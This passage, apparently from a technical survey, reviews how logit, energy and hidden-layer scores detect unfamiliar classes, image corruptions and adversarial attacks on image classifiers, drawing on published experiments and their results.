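Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that logit-based scores detect new classes by the absence of familiar features, not by the presence of strange ones. They trained a DenseNet on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many penultimate activations exceeded 1. Images of the known classes averaged about ten such activations, and images of the other four averaged about six. With fewer strong activations to add up, the largest logit is usually smaller.

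They also tested the idea by heavily blurring the object in photographs of everyday objects, leaving the background and the object's outline unchanged. Activations that fell must have depended on the object. When they blurred the known objects but not the new ones, MaxLogit's AUROC for telling the two apart dropped from 0.671 to 0.540. Losing familiar detail was therefore enough to make known objects score much like new ones.

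In this experiment, blur lowered the logits of known objects, which caused errors because the detector was supposed to accept those objects as normal. In shift detection, where blurred images should be flagged, the same drop would produce correct alarms.

Dietterich and Guyer then looked at which features lowered the logits of new objects. For the image with the smallest top logit, the features that blurring affected lowered that logit by about 7.5. Of this, 6.2 came from features that normally activate when the object is present and raise the logit. Across all 857 images of new classes, features of this type accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

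Training on more classes also improved detection. With ten known CIFAR-100 classes, MaxLogit scored 0.757 at detecting ten new ones. Adding 80 other classes to the training data, while still computing the score from only the original ten, raised this to 0.886. Many features became more specialised, so a new object was less likely to activate them by accident.

The hypothesis fits the results on severe corruptions, where the energy score and MSP do well. Heavy blur or fog removes the details that familiar features respond to. A brighter image keeps most of these details and is hard to detect. The hypothesis also limits how much narrow directions can explain. On the four held-out CIFAR-10 classes, MDS scored only 0.597, compared with 0.883 for MaxLogit, although the narrow components worked well on house numbers.

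### Large activations for strong attacks

Dietterich and Guyer predicted that an attacker could easily raise a logit and so hide a new object, but they did not test this. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) compares iterative attacks with random noise of about the same size and finds that the attacks move the feature vector much further. The movement is unusually large along the difference between two classes' weight vectors, w_k − w_y, where k is the wrong class and y the correct one. Since each logit is a weighted sum of the features, this is the direction in which a movement of a given size most increases the wrong logit relative to the correct one.

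Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, connect attacks to the energy score by splitting the cross-entropy loss into two energies:

L = E(x, y) − E(x)

Here E(x, y) = −z_y is the negative logit of the correct class, and E(x) is the usual energy score with T = 1. An untargeted attack can raise the loss by increasing E(x, y) or by lowering E(x).

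In the earlier PGD example, the logits changed from 4, 2 and 1 to 1, 6 and 1. E(x, y) rose from −4 to −1, and E(x) fell from −4.17 to −6.01. The loss therefore rose by 4.84, of which 3 came from the drop in the correct class's logit and 1.84 from the drop in energy. A detector that uses energy measures only the drop in energy, which it treats as a sign that the input is normal.

Targeted attacks aim for a chosen class t, so they lower E(x, t) − E(x) instead. The first term pushes the target's logit up, and the second pushes the energy up. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) found in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* that untargeted attacks gave images lower energy than the originals, while targeted attacks gave them higher energy. An energy detector that misses untargeted PGD might therefore catch a targeted version with the same budget. The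 2025 work extended the comparison to ten attacks, all limited to 8/255, on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, and found that the energy shift varied by attack.

*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) uses a simple threshold on the logits to detect adversarial examples whose logits are far above those of natural images. Attacks can produce such logits when they continue optimising long after the label has changed.

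The size of the activations would also explain why KNN, which usually scales each feature vector to length 1, did far better than energy on the PGD images of Lorenz and colleagues. This is only a correlation, since the two scores differ in other ways. Running KNN on the same images with and without the scaling would be a cleaner test.

Some attacks lower the top logit instead of raising it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) reports an average top logit of 16.5 for clean handwritten digits, 10.8 for BIM, 8.8 for FGSM and 3.4 for DeepFool. BIM lowered the top logit even though it closely resembles PGD. The paper suggests that pushing the other logits down may be easier than pushing the target's up. On that network, a low top logit would be a warning sign for attacks as well as for unfamiliar images.

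### Early and late layers

A corruption changes pixels directly, so the first layers should register it. Guglielmo and Masana found that early layers separated corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones well. Across 19 corruptions, the energy of the best hidden layer scored between 0.83 and 1.00, while the energy of the logits scored between 0.57 and 0.92. The gain was especially large for changes in colour saturation, where the score rose from 0.575 to 0.910. These figures are correlations, and the hidden-layer scores are upper limits, as in the earlier table.

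Retraining every layer on unfamiliar objects to strengthen the signal had mixed results. AUROC rose from 0.800 to 0.997 on pixelation but fell from 0.794 to 0.661 on zoom blur. A layer's response to new objects therefore does not reliably predict its response to image damage.

An adversarial perturbation is tiny at the input and has its main effect in later layers. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) hypothesizes that, as an attack gets stronger, it moves an image mainly away from the surface on which normal data lie, not along it, and that this departure is clearer in successive hidden layers than in the pixels. The large feature movements in *The Odds are Odd* fit this account, as does the result for BROAD's ResNet-50, whose first block separated severe noise much better than it did white-box PGD.

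Using early layers to detect corruptions and late layers to detect attacks is only a rough rule. In BROAD, the first block did slightly worse than guessing on defocus blur, and Lee and colleagues found that early layers often detected DeepFool attacks better than the last layer did.

Guglielmo and Masana also compared architectures, but only on new classes. The table lists AUROCs for ImageNet, first for the logits and then for the best hidden layer.

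| Network | New classes similar to known ones | Less similar classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.759 → 0.790 | 0.895 → 0.898 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.652 → 0.852 | 0.817 → 0.945 |
| ViT-B-16, a vision transformer | 0.629 → 0.741 | 0.787 → 0.884 |

Choosing a hidden layer helped the transformer more than the ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, however, the transformer's best hidden layer scored 0.794 on similar classes, compared with 0.909 for its logits. These tests show that a transformer's hidden layers can hold information missing from its logits. They included no corruptions or attacks, so they don't show which layers respond to either.

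### Coarse and fine detail

Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, asked whether this distinction explains which corruptions harm a classifier. For a corruption C and an image X, they measured the share of the change that lies at high frequencies:

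‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

The filter H keeps only high frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has proportionally more high-frequency content than a natural image. Many kinds of blur also count as high-frequency changes because they remove or alter fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

They then trained networks with an input filter that removed either the fine detail or the coarse structure. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all severities.

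| Filter | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Brightness | Shot noise | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 94.9% | 67.7% | 72.7% |
| Keeps low frequencies | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 90.0% | 74.5% | 89.3% |
| Keeps high frequencies | 93.8% | 88.1% | 78.1% | 92.8% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

Removing fine detail helped on noise and blur but hurt on fog and contrast, as the frequency account predicts. But when Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The account failed here because fog has a structure that its frequencies alone don't capture.

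The experiments measure accuracy, so applying their results to detectors requires a further inference. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes only the lowest frequency, so if frequency determined detection, detectors should respond to a brightness change more as they do to fog than to noise. Neither detector matched this prediction in Kozyra and Reinert's CIFAR-10 results. The energy score detected fog and Gaussian noise about equally well and brightness less well, while ODIN detected fog but neither brightness nor noise. Brightness may be hard to detect simply because it does little harm, since it reduced the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' unfiltered network by only 1.4 percentage points.

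Frequency is an even weaker explanation for the gap between corruptions and attacks. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of an ordinary network are spread about evenly over the frequencies, and they describe Gaussian noise the same way. Yet on BROAD's ResNet-50, the energy score easily detected severe noise but failed to detect white-box PGD. Noise and PGD perturbations can have similar frequencies and still move the activations in very different directions.

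The frequencies of an attack also depend on the network. When Yin and colleagues attacked a classifier trained to resist attacks, the perturbations shifted to lower frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measures a network's sensitivity to different frequencies from its input gradient and finds that it varies with the dataset, training method and architecture. PGD follows that gradient, so a detector tuned to the frequencies of attacks on one network may not work on another. An attacker can also search for low-frequency perturbations that cause errors, which is why Yin and colleagues do not expect filters or JPEG compression to stop attacks.

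### Which parts of the image drive the answer

Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the regions that contribute most to a classifier's output. A convolutional layer has several channels k, each with an activation aₖᵢ at every position i. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight wₖ, derived from the gradient of the output with respect to that channel's activations, and adds up the result at each position:

rᵢ = Σₖ wₖaₖᵢ

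Suppose one channel has an activation of 3 on a dog's head and a weight of 1, while another has an activation of 2 on the grass and a weight of 0.5. Multiplying activation by weight gives the head a relevance of 3 and the grass a relevance of 1. If an attack raises the second weight to 2, the relevance of the grass rises to 4 and the grass becomes the brightest area, even though no activation has changed.

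Lorenz and colleagues compared the heatmaps of clean images with those of their attacked versions. They used the mean squared difference, which compares the maps point by point, and the structural similarity index, which compares their overall patterns. When the difference is large, low similarity means that the heatmap has changed completely, while high similarity suggests that the pattern remains but has moved elsewhere in the image.

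DeepFool left the heatmaps very similar on all the datasets and networks, although many individual images still showed clear changes. This similarity is consistent with DeepFool's design, since it stops as soon as the label changes, and may help explain why no detector did well on DeepFool images from ImageNet. DeepFool can change an image's label while hardly changing its heatmap, which fits poorly with the definition that Lorenz and colleagues propose, under which an adversarial image must have a different heatmap from the original.

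The heatmaps don't explain why MSP detects DeepFool much better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, because they were very similar in both cases. One reason may be that a heatmap shows where the evidence is, not how strong it is. If every activation doubles and the weights stay the same, the map keeps its pattern, but the logits and the energy score can change greatly.

This evidence is correlational because Lorenz and colleagues did not alter the heatmaps to see whether detection changed. They also did not measure corrupted images. A heatmap can also change just because the class it explains has changed, since Grad-CAM uses different weights for "dog" and "truck".

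### Invariance learned in training

A classifier can learn to ignore a corruption during training. Yin and colleagues compared networks trained on ordinary images, images with Gaussian noise, adversarially perturbed images, and images altered by AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image changes. They removed the brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because the test set, CIFAR-10-C, includes both. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

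| Training | Fog | Contrast | Brightness | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0% | 82.3% | 94.9% | 67.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 71.9% | 57.0% | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| Attacked images | 72.6% | 77.0% | 87.1% | 82.8% |
| AutoAugment | 94.6% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 78.3% |

Training on noise made the network much better on shot noise but worse on fog and contrast. Training can also help with corruptions that were not in the training data. When Yin and colleagues trained on all the other available corruptions, accuracy on shot noise rose to 93.4%, probably because the training set still contained similar kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog rose only to 90.6%.

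If the activations also change less, a detector loses part of its signal. This does no harm in error detection as long as the classifier is right, but in shift detection the detector will miss more corrupted images. EleutherAI's finding that MDS stopped detecting attacks on a robust classifier is consistent with such a loss, although that classifier may have differed from the standard one in other ways.

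However, a network's activations can change even when its answer does not. The components that Kamoi and Kobayashi found almost useless for classification could shift a lot without changing the label. Brightness changes may be an example. They barely reduce accuracy and are nearly undetectable from the logits of Guglielmo and Masana's network, but they were much easier to detect from its best hidden layer. The network may discard the change in brightness only in its later layers, in which case a detector that uses earlier layers could still find it.

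A direct test would measure how far a corruption moves each layer's output before and after a network learns to ignore it. Yin and colleagues computed such a distance for a clean image X and an altered one X̃:

‖z_h(X) − z_h(X̃)‖

where z_h is the output of layer h. They applied it to five stages of networks trained in five ways, but their altered images contained single waves instead of fog or blur, and they did not test a detector on the same networks.
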